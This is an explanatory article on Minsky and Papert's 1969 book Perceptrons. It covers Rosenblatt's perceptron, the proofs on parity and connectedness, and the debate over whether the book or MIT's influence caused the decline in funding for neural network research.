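# Minsky and Papert's Perceptrons (1969) and the decline of neural network research

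## The perceptron and the dispute over it before 1969

*Perceptrons* (1969), by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, is a mathematical study of a simple kind of neural network, a machine that decides yes-or-no questions about a picture by adding up many small pieces of evidence. Minsky and Papert worked on artificial intelligence at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and most of their book consists of theorems about which questions such a machine can answer and what resources it needs to do so. Popular histories credit the book with ending the funding of neural networks for more than a decade. Research on neural networks later revived, and Dobson and Mosteirin (2025), in *perceptron*, a biography of the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, trace the networks behind today's chatbots directly to the machine that Rosenblatt invented and Minsky and Papert criticised. People therefore still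 argue over whether Minsky and Papert misjudged Rosenblatt's idea, whether readers took the theorems to prove more than they do, and whether the book had much to do with the decline.

### How the machine decides and learns

Rosenblatt worked at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, and meant the perceptron as a model of the brain. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) began by asking how a brain stores information and how the stored information influences recognition and behaviour. He proposed a network in three stages. The first is the retina, a grid of points that are each on or off, onto which a figure is projected. The second is a set of features, which are fixed tests that each give a yes or no answer based on some of the points. Rosenblatt called the units that carry out these tests association units. For example, a unit might have three connections to the retina,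 two that count +1 when their points are on and one that counts −1, and fire when the total reaches 2. It then fires only if the first two points are on and the third is off. Rosenblatt typically wired these connections at random and did not change them afterwards.

The learning takes place in the third stage. A response unit has a weight for each feature, adds up the weights of the features that have fired, and answers yes if the sum passes a threshold. For a figure X, features φ₁ to φₙ (each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no), weights w₁ to wₙ and a threshold θ, the answer is yes exactly when

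w₁φ₁(X) + w₂φ₂(X) + … + wₙφₙ(X) > θ.

Minsky and Papert used this scheme to define the perceptron and kept the name in recognition of Rosenblatt, though they allowed the features to be any fixed tests, random or designed. Researchers now call the machine a single-layer network because only one set of weights can change, although signals cross two sets of connections.

To train a perceptron, an experimenter shows it a figure and compares its answer with the right one. If the answer is correct, nothing changes. If the perceptron wrongly answers no, the experimenter slightly raises the weight of every feature that fired, and if it wrongly answers yes, the experimenter slightly lowers those weights. For example, suppose three features have weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.5, and a figure that should get a yes activates the first and third features. The sum is 0.3, so the perceptron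 wrongly answers no. With a step of 0.1, the first weight rises to 0.3 and the third to 0.2, while the second stays the same because its feature did not fire. The threshold acts like a negative weight on a feature that always fires, so it drops to 0.4. The same figure now scores 0.5, which is above the threshold, and the answer is yes. But these changes may also push a figure that shares the first feature, and that the perceptron had correctly rejected, over the threshold, so the experimenter has to go through the whole set of figures repeatedly.

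In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) proved the perceptron convergence theorem, which states that if some set of weights classifies every figure correctly, and every figure keeps coming back, the perceptron's learning rule will find suitable weights after finitely many corrections, whatever weights it started from.

In 1962 Albert Novikoff published a short proof that shows why the corrections must end. Let w be the vector of weights, starting at zero and including the threshold as one more weight, and let u be a vector of length 1 that solves the problem with margin γ. Each correction adds a figure's feature vector to w or subtracts it, which moves w at least γ further in the direction of u. After t corrections, w is therefore at least γt long. But corrections follow only errors, and when there is an error, w has no positive component in the direction of the correction. Each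 correction therefore increases the squared length of w by at most L², where L is the length of the longest feature vector, so after t corrections w is at most L√t long. Together the two bounds give γt ≤ L√t, and so t ≤ L²/γ².

Minsky later said that he did not believe the result at first and then admired Rosenblatt for having guessed it. Papert proposed a shorter proof, but Rosenblatt found "several logical errors" in it.

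The theorem assumes that suitable weights exist but gives no way to tell whether they do. It also doesn't guarantee that learning will be fast. If the margin γ is tiny, the bound of L²/γ² corrections is finite but too large to be useful. Minsky and Papert stressed this second point. They argued that a real machine has only finitely many settings and could find the right one by trying them all, so a guarantee of eventual success means little until someone shows that learning is faster than exhaustive search.

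### What one layer of weights cannot do

Suitable weights may not exist even when there are only two inputs. Let the features be the inputs x₁ and x₂ themselves. Weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5 compute "and", which is yes only when both inputs are on. "Exclusive-or" is yes when exactly one input is on. Either input alone must produce a yes, so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. With both inputs off, the sum is 0, which must not exceed θ, so θ ≥ 0. With both on, the sum w₁ + w₂ must not exceed θ either. But the first two conditions give w₁ + w₂ > 2θ, and 2θ ≥ θ because θ ≥ 0, so no weights satisfy all four conditions.

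If the four input pairs are drawn as the corners of a square, the perceptron's weights and threshold define a straight line with the yes answers on one side. A line can separate the single yes corner of "and" from the other three. But the two yes corners of exclusive-or are diagonally opposite, so no line can separate them from the other two. Mathematicians call a function linearly separable if such a line exists, or a flat surface when there are more than two inputs. Of the 16 yes-or-no functions of two inputs, only exclusive-or and its opposite are not linearly separable. The separable proportion falls quickly as inputs are added, to 104 of 256 functions for three inputs and 1,882 of 65,536 for four.

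Adding one hidden unit between the inputs and the output lets the network compute exclusive-or. The hidden unit, h, fires when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5 and connects to the output with a weight of −2. The inputs keep their weights of 1, and the output's threshold is 0.5.

| x₁ | x₂ | h | x₁ + x₂ − 2h | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
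| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

The limits of single-layer perceptrons were known before 1969. In a 1961 review of self-organising systems, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or as an example of a function that a single layer cannot compute, and pointed out that several layers can compute any logical function. Hawkins added that nobody had a general method for training the intermediate layers.

The common claim that perceptrons cannot compute exclusive-or is true only if each feature depends on at most one input point. The hidden unit in the table computes "and" with weights that don't need to change, so it qualifies as a feature in Rosenblatt's sense. A perceptron with an association unit that receives both inputs can therefore compute exclusive-or.

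What a perceptron can learn therefore depends on which features it has, and Rosenblatt had theorems about that as well. With one association unit for every possible pattern on the retina, a perceptron can learn any classification. Rosenblatt called this solution "clearly uneconomical", and a retina of 400 points would need 2⁴⁰⁰ units. Once the figures outnumber the association units, there is always at least one way to classify them that no weights can produce. As the number of figures grows further, almost certainly no weights can produce a classification picked at random. These results count all classifications, whether or not they are of interest. Minsky and Papert would instead ask how many points a single feature has to depend on for a perceptron to answer particular geometrical questions.

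### The Navy's announcement and the Mark I

In July 1958 the US Navy's Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funded Rosenblatt's work, presented the perceptron to reporters in Washington. With no machine to show, Rosenblatt ran a simulation on the Weather Bureau's IBM 704, a two-million-dollar digital computer. The program received 100 squares, placed at random on the left or right of a field, and identified the correct side 97 times. Rosenblatt said that it had learned the difference after thirty or forty squares.

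The task was about as easy for a perceptron as a task can be. If every point on the right has a positive weight and every point on the left a negative one, the weighted sum is enough to tell which side a square is on. Minsky and Papert later used nearly the same problem, whether a seesaw loaded with pebbles will tip to the right, as an elementary example of weighted voting. The program did not need to recognize that the figures were squares. It could not have learned to tell squares from triangles of similar size if both had appeared at random on either side, because it treated two figures as similar only to the extent that they covered the same points of the retina.

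Newspapers made bolder claims for the perceptron. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected its embryonic computer to walk, talk, reproduce itself and "be conscious of its existence", and repeated predictions that later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and translate speech. Its headline on 13 July was "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* links that headline to the Mark I, the hardware perceptron, which Rosenblatt's team had not yet built. A newspaper in Tulsa, Oklahoma, ran the headline "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks".

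Rosenblatt compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", which was a little unfair, since the *Times* attributed several of the predictions to Rosenblatt himself. In 1959 he wrote, in a publication of his own, of a machine "capable of having original ideas". Marshall Yovits, who oversaw the project at ONR, later defended the publicity, arguing that a government office must show the public what it is paying for. Dobson and Mosteirin think it unclear who oversold the perceptron, and the record supports them. Not all the critics held the publicity against the field. Minsky and Papert wrote that the solemn experts who complained of "exaggerated claims" had been, on balance, much more in the wrong than the enthusiasts.

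The team finished the Mark I at the end of 1959. It filled a room and had 400 photocells in a 20-by-20 grid, 512 association units and 8 response units. Wires on a large patch panel connected each association unit to as many as 40 randomly chosen photocells, and electric motors set the weights by turning potentiometers. Bernard Widrow, a Stanford engineer who published a rival learning rule with Marcian Hoff in 1960, remembered taking a machine the size of a small suitcase to Rosenblatt's laboratory, solving a small problem with it, and watching the perceptron struggle with the same problem. Widrow blamed the random wiring, which breaks up a pattern's structure. He recalled that Rosenblatt kept it because he believed the retina is wired that way. This is one competitor's memory, but Minsky shared the complaint about random features.

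### The limits that Rosenblatt listed

Rosenblatt's 1962 book is surprisingly frank about the perceptron's limits, given the headlines about Rosenblatt's work. It says that a simple perceptron has no capacity for "pure generalization". If the machine has learned to respond to a square on the left of the retina, it will not respond to a square on the right that covers none of the same points. It also cannot recognize a relation such as "the triangle is inside the circle", except by learning every case by rote. Rosenblatt added that the machine needs too many association units, takes too long to learn, and depends on an outside judge to correct it.

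Rosenblatt thought that networks with more layers, or with connections inside a layer, could largely fix these faults. The exception was the analysis of a complex scene into its parts, which includes the figure-ground problem of picking out one object as a unit against its surroundings. Rosenblatt's closing list of fifteen open problems included finding a way to train the connections in earlier layers, but he described the first twelve as "mopping-up" operations. He called the thirteenth, figure and ground, and the fourteenth, abstract concepts and topological relations, the "most baffling impediments" to further progress.

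Minsky had said much the same a year earlier. In a 1961 survey, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that perceptrons with simple random connections could "probably never" recognise "the class of figures having two separated parts". Well before *Perceptrons*, then, Minsky and Rosenblatt agreed on roughly where the simple machine failed, but Rosenblatt took the failures as a reason to study richer networks, while Minsky took them as a reason to work on something else.

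### Minsky, Papert and the symbolic approach

Minsky had built neural networks himself before he came to this view. He and Rosenblatt had been schoolmates at the Bronx High School of Science. In 1951 Minsky and Dean Edmonds built a learning machine of about forty artificial neurons out of vacuum tubes, and Minsky wrote his 1954 doctoral thesis at Princeton on neural networks. By the end of the decade he had become a leader of symbolic AI, which builds intelligence from programs that manipulate explicit symbols and rules. The other leading figures were Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles, and John McCarthy, who designed the programming language LISP. Minsky argued that symbolic programs start with knowledge suited to their problem, whereas a self-organising network has to learn everything from scratch.

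Rosenblatt objected to the symbolic theorists' basic method. He argued that they first specified the performance they wanted and then designed a machine to deliver it, whereas a student of networks specified only the general constraints on a class of physical systems and then investigated which psychological abilities emerged. He therefore denied that the perceptron was an invention for pattern recognition, but the symbolic researchers still judged it as one. In 1963, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought*, the main collection of early AI papers, because they found the progress there "barely discernible".

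Minsky and Rosenblatt argued about this in person at conferences, and colleagues remembered their quarrels as a spectator sport. They were more polite in print, where Rosenblatt recommended Minsky's survey as an "entertaining statement of the views of the loyal opposition".

Papert, a South African mathematician who had studied learning with the psychologist Jean Piaget in Geneva, arrived at MIT about 1963, and he and Minsky began the book around then. Their group belonged to Project MAC, MIT's large computing research programme, until it became the separate Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1970. Rosenblatt had meanwhile moved to Cornell University, where he continued working with perceptrons through the 1960s. He died in a sailing accident in 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

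Minsky and Papert spent about six years on the book. They were sure from early on that perceptrons could not tell whether a figure is in one piece, but they later recalled that turning Minsky's "probably never" into a proof took many months of work.

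## What the book proved about parity and connectedness

Minsky and Papert measured a perceptron by its order, the largest number of retina points that any one of its features depends on. They called a yes-or-no question about the figure on the retina a predicate, and defined its order as the smallest order of any perceptron that can compute it. Whether more than ten points are on is a predicate of order 1, because a perceptron can give every point a weight of 1 and set the threshold at 10. Whether exactly ten points are on has order 2. If n points are on, 20n − n² reaches 100 only when n is 10, and a perceptron can obtain n² by counting single points and pairs, because n points contain n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

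Minsky and Papert's results depend on a limit of this kind. Any fixed test can serve as a feature, so without a limit, one feature could be the very predicate that the perceptron has to compute, and the weighted sum would just pass on its answer. "If we do not make restrictions," Minsky and Papert wrote, "we do not get a theory." Their results are therefore compatible with Rosenblatt's theorem that a perceptron with enough features can learn any classification. Kirdin, Sidorov and Zolotykh (2022) compare the two and explain that the perceptron's limits appear only when each feature has few connections or covers a small area, and that a perceptron without those restrictions can solve even a version of a maze problem.

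Exclusive-or has order 2 in these terms, because the score x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ needs one feature that depends on both inputs. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967), an article that anticipates much of the book, used exclusive-or as a textbook example.

### Why parity needs a feature that examines every point

Exclusive-or is the smallest interesting case of parity, the question of whether an odd number of points are on. Minsky and Papert proved that parity has order |R|, where |R| is the number of points in the retina, which means that at least one feature must examine every point.

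The proof begins by replacing every feature with a combination of masks. A mask is a feature that outputs 1 exactly when every point in a given set is on, so the mask for the points x₁ and x₂ is the product x₁x₂. An association unit that fires only if x₁ and x₂ are on and x₃ is off has the output x₁x₂(1 − x₃), which multiplies out to x₁x₂ − x₁x₂x₃, one mask minus another. Any feature can be converted by writing each pattern for which it outputs 1 as a product of this kind, adding the products, and multiplying out. The resulting masks depend only on points that the original feature depended on, so any perceptron of order k can be rewritten using masks of at most k points.

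The second step uses the fact that parity depends only on how many points are on. A perceptron that computes parity therefore still does so after any shuffle of the retina's points. Every shuffled version scores above the threshold for odd figures and at or below it for even ones, so a perceptron whose weights are the average over all possible shuffles does too. This averaged perceptron also computes parity, and it gives all masks of the same size the same weight. Minsky and Papert's group invariance theorem generalizes this argument. If certain rearrangements of the retina leave a predicate unchanged and turn the available features only into one another, a perceptron that computes the predicate can give equal weights to any features that the rearrangements exchange.

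After the averaging, the score depends only on the number of active points. A figure with n active points satisfies n masks of one point, n(n − 1)/2 masks of two points, n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 masks of three, and so on. Each count is a polynomial in n whose degree is the size of the mask. The score minus the threshold is therefore a polynomial in n of degree at most k.

This polynomial must be negative when n is 0, positive when n is 1, negative when n is 2, and so on up to |R|. (If it is zero at an even number, a slightly higher threshold makes it negative without changing any answer.) Its graph must cross zero between each number and the next, so it crosses at least |R| times. A polynomial of degree k can cross zero at most k times, so k is at least |R|. It cannot be more, because there are only |R| points to examine.

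With three points, the required signs are −, +, −, + as the number of points that are on rises from zero to three. A parabola can cross zero only twice, so no perceptron of order 2 can compute parity here. A cubic can cross three times, so order 3 is enough. One solution gives weights of 1 to single points, −2 to pairs and 4 to the triple, with a threshold of ½.

| Points on | Single points | Pairs | Triples | Score | Answer |
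|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | even |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | odd |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 | even |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 − 6 + 4 = 1 | odd |

The weights double in size with each extra point in the mask, and Minsky and Papert showed that this growth is unavoidable. For odd figures to score at least 1 more than even ones, the average weight of the masks with j points must be at least 2^(j−1) in size. For a retina of only 20 points, the largest weight is then over half a million. They also proved that a perceptron built from masks needs every possible mask, or about a million for 20 points.

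The convergence theorem still guarantees that the learning rule will find these weights, but only the completely filled retina activates the largest mask, and each correction changes that mask's weight by one small step. The number of times the perceptron must be shown that figure therefore grows exponentially with the size of the retina. Minsky and Papert estimated that storing the weights takes twice as much memory as a lookup table listing all the even figures. Both problems depend on using masks. A single feature that computed parity by itself would need no large weights, but building it would require already having a way to compute parity.

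### Connectedness

Parity is an unusual property to test in a picture, and Minsky and Papert cared more about connectedness, or whether a figure is in one piece. They counted two points as neighbours if their squares on the retina share an edge, and called a figure connected if each of its points can be reached from every other by moving between neighbouring points of the figure.

Minsky and Papert first considered diameter-limited perceptrons, in which each feature depends only on a small patch of the retina. Suppose a figure has three long horizontal bars, one above another, and a short upright at each end links the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. If both uprights go up, the figure has two pieces: a closed loop formed by the top and middle bars, and the separate bottom bar. If one goes up and the other down, the three bars form a single winding piece. If both go down,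 the top bar is separate and the figure again has two pieces.

Suppose that a diameter-limited perceptron could classify these four figures, and that the bars are much longer than the patch any feature covers. With both uprights up, the figure is disconnected, so its score must not exceed the threshold; say it is 1 below. Moving either upright down connects the figure, so each move alone must add more than 1. No feature covers both ends, so if both uprights move, the two increases add up and the score ends more than 1 above the threshold. The perceptron therefore classifies the figure as connected, when it is not. This holds for any choice of weights, so no training procedure can prevent the error.

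The proof that a diameter-limited perceptron cannot recognize connectedness has the same form as the argument about exclusive-or, with the two ends of the figure in place of the two inputs. Like that argument, it fails if a feature can examine any two points, because the feature can then take one from each end. A diameter-limited perceptron cannot even tell whether exactly one point of the retina is on, though this predicate has order 2.

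Minsky and Papert also ruled out perceptrons of limited order by reducing parity to connectedness, using a construction that David Huffman suggested. The construction is an electrical network, drawn as a figure on the retina, that is in one piece exactly when an even number of its switches are on. Each point of the drawing either stays the same or depends on one switch, so a feature that uses k points depends on at most k switches. A perceptron of order k that could recognise connected figures could therefore also determine whether the number of active switches is even. For n switches that requires order n, so k must be at least n.

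How fast the order grows depends on how many switches fit on the retina. Huffman's network has a separate branch for every even combination of switches, so each added switch roughly doubles its size. The proof therefore shows only that the order grows at least as fast as log |R|. This is a weak bound, since doubling the retina might raise the order by just one. Minsky and Papert had a more direct proof that gave a bound of roughly the cube root of |R|, and they raised this to the square root in a note added before the 1967 article went to press.

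They obtained a much higher lower bound for a torus, a retina whose opposite edges meet to form the surface of a ring. Two wires run along the ring on opposite sides of the tube and pass through a row of switches. Each switch either lets the wires run straight on or swaps them by sending each halfway round the tube, so that they don't touch. If the number of swaps is even, each wire returns to its own beginning, forming two loops, but if it is odd, each wire runs into the other, forming one. Each switch takes up 12 points, so the order is at least |R|/12.

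Minsky and Papert gave the example of a torus of 100 × 100 points, where some features must examine "many hundreds of points". This agrees with the bound of one twelfth of the points, which is about 833 here.

### What perceptrons of low order can compute

Connectedness is a topological property, which means it doesn't change when a figure is stretched or bent without tearing it or joining separate parts. Minsky and Papert showed that the only topological predicates whose order stays fixed as the retina grows are those that depend solely on the figure's Euler number, the number of its pieces minus the number of its holes.

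A perceptron can compute the Euler number from small neighbourhoods. It counts the active points, subtracts the number of neighbouring pairs, and adds the number of filled 2 × 2 blocks. A ring of eight points around an empty one has eight neighbouring pairs and no filled block, which gives 0, as it should for one piece with one hole. No mask has more than four points, so a perceptron of order 4 can count the pieces of figures without holes on a retina of any size. It cannot tell one piece without a hole from two pieces, one of which has a hole, because both have an Euler number of 1. All four figures made of bars and uprights also have that number.

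Some geometrical predicates are easier for a perceptron than they look. A figure is not convex if the midpoint of two of its points lies outside it. A perceptron can have a feature for each pair of points that fires when both are in the figure and their midpoint is not, and classify the figure as convex if no feature fires. Each feature examines three points, so convexity has order 3 at most. With similar methods, Minsky and Papert found that recognising the outline of a complete circle takes order 4 at most, and that recognising a hollow square takes only order 3, though they would have guessed 4.

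Minsky and Papert warned against reading too much into results such as the low-order test for convexity. On a retina of 10,000 points, the test may need up to 50 million features, one for each pair of points, and a single missing point inside the figure is enough to change the answer. They wrote that low-order solutions often have the character of a "trick", and a slight change in the definition of the pattern can ruin them.

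Combining two low-order predicates can produce one of high order. Suppose the retina is divided into three equal regions, A, B and C. The predicate "more points are on in A than in C" has order 1, and so does "more points are on in B than in C". But the order of the predicate "both are true" grows without limit as the regions grow. Bruce and Easdown (1992), in *The AND/OR theorem for perceptrons*, amended the book's proof of this result and then proved a stronger version.

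### The comparison with a serial computer

Minsky and Papert also asked how hard the same predicates are to compute on an ordinary computer, which examines one point at a time. To compute parity, the computer needs to store only its position on the retina and whether the count so far is odd or even.

Connectedness takes a little more work to test. The program scans the retina in a fixed order. After it finds the first point of the figure, it keeps scanning, and whenever it passes from a blank point to a point of the figure, it notes the place and follows the boundary from there. If it reaches a point earlier in the scanning order, this part of the figure belongs to a piece it has already met, and it resumes the scan. If it returns to the noted place without reaching an earlier point, it has found a new piece, and the figure is disconnected. If the scan ends without finding a new piece, the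 figure is connected.

The program has to remember two positions, one for the scan and one for the point on the boundary. This takes about 2 log₂ |R| binary digits, or 27 for a retina of 10,000 points. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) notes that Minsky and Papert said in the book that the small amount of memory surprised them, and added that simple programs could handle all the patterns they had discussed.

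The two machines use different resources, however. A perceptron computes all its features at once, while the program has to visit the points one after another and takes longer on a larger retina. Minsky and Papert knew this, and had hoped to find the rate at which one could trade extra hardware for time. Their theorems establish that a perceptron needs a great deal of hardware to compute connectedness, but they do not show that every parallel machine would need as much.

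### Whether the theorems were relevant

H. D. Block, a Cornell mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt on the perceptron, reviewed the book in 1970. He admired the mathematics but called the title "seriously misleading", because Minsky and Papert had applied the name of a large class of machines to its simplest members. He also questioned their choice of problems. People cannot see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. The book's cover shows two patterns, one connected and one not, and hardly anyone can tell by looking which is which. Block argued that Rosenblatt was trying to approximate human perception and would have thought less of a machine that surpassed it.

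This answer works well for parity but only partly for connectedness. People fail with the mazes on the book's cover, but they have little trouble with three bars and two uprights, and a diameter-limited perceptron fails with those too. Rosenblatt had counted the closely related figure-ground problem among the hardest, so he could hardly have dismissed connectedness as something no model of perception needs to solve.

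Block also objected that Minsky and Papert had treated the simple perceptron as "the final structure", when Rosenblatt's group had considered it a "temporary handhold". According to Block, whom Olazaran quotes, the group studied it first because it showed that a network could learn at all, and they expected more from networks with several layers, feedback, and connections within a layer.

Bernard Widrow, the Stanford engineer with the rival learning rule, recalled in an interview with Olazaran that he had concluded Minsky and Papert defined the perceptron so narrowly that they could prove it couldn't do anything. He thought their mathematics was good but "pretty much irrelevant", because his own group was already working with more complicated networks.

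Minsky and Papert chose the narrow definition because it preserves the perceptron's appeal as a parallel machine. Each feature does a small, easy job without waiting for the others, and the sum combines the results into a judgement about the whole. If a feature has to examine hundreds of points, it does the difficult work itself, and the perceptron scheme no longer explains how that work is done. There are also so many possible features of that size that a modest random selection will almost certainly miss the useful ones. They had seen many experiments in which a perceptron did well on a small problem and deteriorated as the problem grew, and they wanted a theory that would predict this before anyone built the larger machine. They did not object to learning as such, and thought that a perceptron whose features suited a task of low order had a good chance of improving with practice.

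Rosenblatt's own Mark I was also limited in order. Its wiring makes it a perceptron of order 40 or less, so the parity theorem applies to it directly, and no setting of its weights could have computed the parity of its 400-point retina. Widrow's criticism that the definition was too narrow is therefore unfair to the book as a study of the machines that people had built and publicised, though it is fair about the networks that he and Rosenblatt hoped to build next, which the theorems about order do not cover. But Widrow also told Olazaran that his group had tried repeatedly to train networks with two adjustable layers and had never found a general rule for it.

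## Did the book, or MIT, cause the decline in funding?

By the time *Perceptrons* appeared, Widrow had given up looking for that rule and had left neural networks. His departure doesn't fit well with the popular story, in which funding stopped because Minsky and Papert published their theorems in 1969. That story depends on four claims: neural network research was healthy until 1969, the book's arguments reached researchers and the officials who funded them, those officials withdrew money because of the arguments, and they would otherwise have continued funding the research. There is good evidence that the arguments reached people, though mostly before the book did, but only weak evidence for the other three claims.

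Much of the evidence also comes from memory. Olazaran interviewed many of the participants about twenty years after the events, when neural networks were popular again and nearly all of them had some reason to prefer one version of the past. The dates and amounts of money they gave are approximate, and some are wrong.

### The groups that gave up before 1969

Besides Rosenblatt's group at Cornell, two American groups led the early work on neural networks: Widrow's at Stanford University and Charles Rosen's at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Both had turned to other work by about 1967.

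Widrow's group built a machine called Madaline, in which several trainable units each answered yes or no and a fixed second layer combined their answers. The group wanted to train the second layer too, and in 1962 Widrow described a procedure for doing so. When the network gave a wrong answer, the experimenter looked for the smallest set of first-layer units whose adjustment would correct it, and adjusted the second layer only if no such set existed. The procedure worked on a network with three units in the first layer and one in the second, but Widrow had no guarantee that it would work in general.

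Meanwhile, the group's rule for a single layer was succeeding in adaptive filters, which are circuits that adjust their own weights to remove the unwanted part of a signal. Widrow's group used the idea to make antennas that became less sensitive in the direction of a jamming signal. The antenna needed only one unit, without a threshold, and Widrow could prove that it would work. Engineers at Bell Laboratories put similar filters into telephone equipment to cancel echoes and speed up data transmission.

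Widrow remembered choosing between work that delighted his group and work that frustrated it. He dated the choice to 1965 or 1966, when he said his colleague Hoff left to join Intel. Intel was founded in 1968, so he must have misremembered something, but the group published its work on adaptive antennas in 1967, two years before *Perceptrons*.

Rosen's group at SRI had built Minos, another machine with one layer of adjustable weights, and it met the same obstacle. Nils Nilsson, a member of the group, wrote in 1965 that nobody knew an efficient way to adjust both layers at once. *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks* (Liu, 2024) quotes Nilsson's later memory of Rosen working through scheme after scheme by hand on pads of squared paper. The money for Minos ran out in 1966. "It was getting harder to do a little more each time," Rosen said, and the gains no longer seemed worth the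 effort.

Researchers at SRI also found other work in AI more attractive than neural networks. In 1963 Larry Roberts, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, wrote a program that turned pictures of blocks into line drawings and compared them with stored descriptions of solid shapes. It impressed SRI's vision researchers. Rosen gathered fifteen to twenty-five people, who spent three or four months looking for a project that would take them into the main fields of AI. They chose a mobile robot, later named Shakey, which found its way around large blocks using symbolic programs that made plans and kept a model of the room.

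Two of the three leading groups had left neural network research before the book was published in 1969, so it cannot have caused their departure. This does not rule out Minsky's influence, because he had been making the same case in person for years.

### What the criticism did

Rosen remembered that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Minsky had consulted for SRI a couple of times and knew Minos well. His criticism also reached at least one funder. Yovits, who oversaw Rosenblatt's project at ONR, complained that many people at MIT had disparaged everything Rosenblatt did and much of what ONR did to support him.

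Funding was one of Minsky and Papert's concerns. Minsky recalled that by 1965 neural network researchers were asking for bigger machines, although the existing ones seemed to be making no progress, and that he and Papert set out to establish what such machines could do. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admitted to "some hostility" in the energy behind the research. He wrote that they were driven partly by seeing money and effort go into practical applications of neural networks that he considered misguided. But he said their main motivation was to find a rigorous way to decide which tasks suit a given kind of machine.

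Minsky himself made the boldest claim about the book's effect. In a 1981 interview that Liu quotes, he said that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons up to 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". His explanation at the time did not involve grants. He said the book was "too good" because he and Papert had settled all the easy conjectures and left nothing for students to do, so ten years went by without another significant paper. He gave no count of papers for those years, and several important ones did appear.

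When Olazaran interviewed him, Minsky gave a different account. "The story of DARPA and all that is just a myth," he said, referring to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA in the 1960s). He said the real trouble was that nobody had any good ideas. The two accounts are compatible if the book discouraged researchers without affecting their grants, but the change of emphasis was convenient for Minsky, because neural networks were a defeated rival in 1981 and had come back by the time of the later interview.

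Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks while he was a professor at MIT from 1967 to 1975, wrote in 1989 that he had witnessed Minsky and Papert's "intellectual indifference and political hostility" to his discoveries. He added that everyone who managed to work on neural networks in those decades could attest to the dampening effect. Grossberg was a competitor with a grievance about the neglect of his work, but he was there, and his account matches what Rosen and Yovits said about MIT in earlier years. However, he described hostility and did not mention a lost grant.

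### What the funders paid

The best witness on the grants is Marvin Denicoff, who worked at ONR from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s and sometimes funded AI projects jointly with ARPA. His figures differ from those of Richard O'Brien, the head of biological sciences at Cornell, who spoke at a tribute to Rosenblatt in July 1971.

| Money | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ONR's spending on the perceptron, 1958 | $40,000 | Press reports, cited by Dobson and Mosteirin |
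| ONR's planned spending on it, 1959 | $100,000 | The same reports |
| ONR's usual level of support, 1960s | $40,000–50,000 | Denicoff's recollection |
| ARPA's level of support, 1960s | Hundreds of thousands of dollars, or even millions | Denicoff's recollection |
| Rosenblatt's research grants, "a few years" before 1971 | Hundreds of thousands of dollars a year | O'Brien's tribute |

Denicoff said that Rosenblatt never got as much money as he needed from ONR, ARPA or the National Science Foundation, and was certain that this happened well before the book came out. He attributed it to Rosenblatt doing "traditional science" and not promising a large practical return. Yovits recalled that investigators had begun to lose interest because the perceptron worked in a simple way but seemed to have no future. He thought that even with more money, a large machine would have been pointless given the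 electronics of the time. He also remembered that Rosenblatt never received a security clearance because of his involvement in a peace movement during the Korean War. ONR worked with him anyway, but the lack of a clearance can't have helped him with other military sponsors.

O'Brien remembered Rosenblatt as better funded, but said his money had "melted like summer snow". He blamed the Mansfield Amendment, a condition Congress attached to the Pentagon's budget for 1970. It allowed the Pentagon to support only research directly relevant to a military need.

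The two accounts may differ because O'Brien was adding up all of Rosenblatt's grants, while Denicoff was talking about the large sums that Rosenblatt wanted for perceptrons. In the later 1960s Rosenblatt also ran experiments on whether memories could be transferred between rats, and worked on a method of detecting planets around other stars. Only the grant records could settle the matter. But neither O'Brien nor Denicoff blamed the book. According to Dobson and Mosteirin, Rosenblatt continued to receive money under ONR's contract with Cornell after the book appeared, until 1971, the year he died.

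The amendment also makes it hard to tell whether the book caused any fall in funding after 1969. Congress passed it the year the book came out, so a grant that ended in 1970 could have ended because of either. The growth of American science budgets had already slowed from about 1965, and during the Vietnam War the military agencies looked much more closely at what their research was good for. Symbolic AI was affected too, and ARPA stopped funding Shakey in the 1970s. But general austerity cannot explain why ARPA had spent so heavily on symbolic AI before then and nothing comparable on Rosenblatt. MIT's influence is a more plausible explanation for that difference.

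### MIT and ARPA's chosen centres

The sociologist James Fleck estimated that ARPA supplied about 75% of American funding for AI for ten years from 1964. The agency preferred to concentrate its money in a few places, chiefly MIT, Stanford University and the Carnegie Institute of Technology. Computers were so expensive that other groups could hardly compete. Rosen's group at SRI, for example, did not get a computer for its simulations until 1964, late in the Minos project. Minsky and the other leaders of symbolic AI therefore had most of the money and the best machines, whether or not funders consulted them about perceptrons.

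SRI's shift from perceptrons to building the robot Shakey gives some idea of how this worked. The group needed someone who knew the programming language LISP and had used large computers, so it hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's. Rosen and his colleagues then spent eighteen months to two years persuading ARPA to pay for the robot. Rosen said this was difficult because some of the people they had to convince "didn't like perceptrons" and knew that the group had worked on them.

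Minsky cited Raphael's arrival as a sign that the perceptron was "really dead". The arrival looks more like a result of SRI's change of direction than a cause, since the group had already run out of ideas for Minos and was running out of money. Rosen's trouble with ARPA is better evidence, because it shows that dislike of perceptrons played a part in funding decisions before 1969. However, his group was trying to move away from perceptrons and eventually got its grant.

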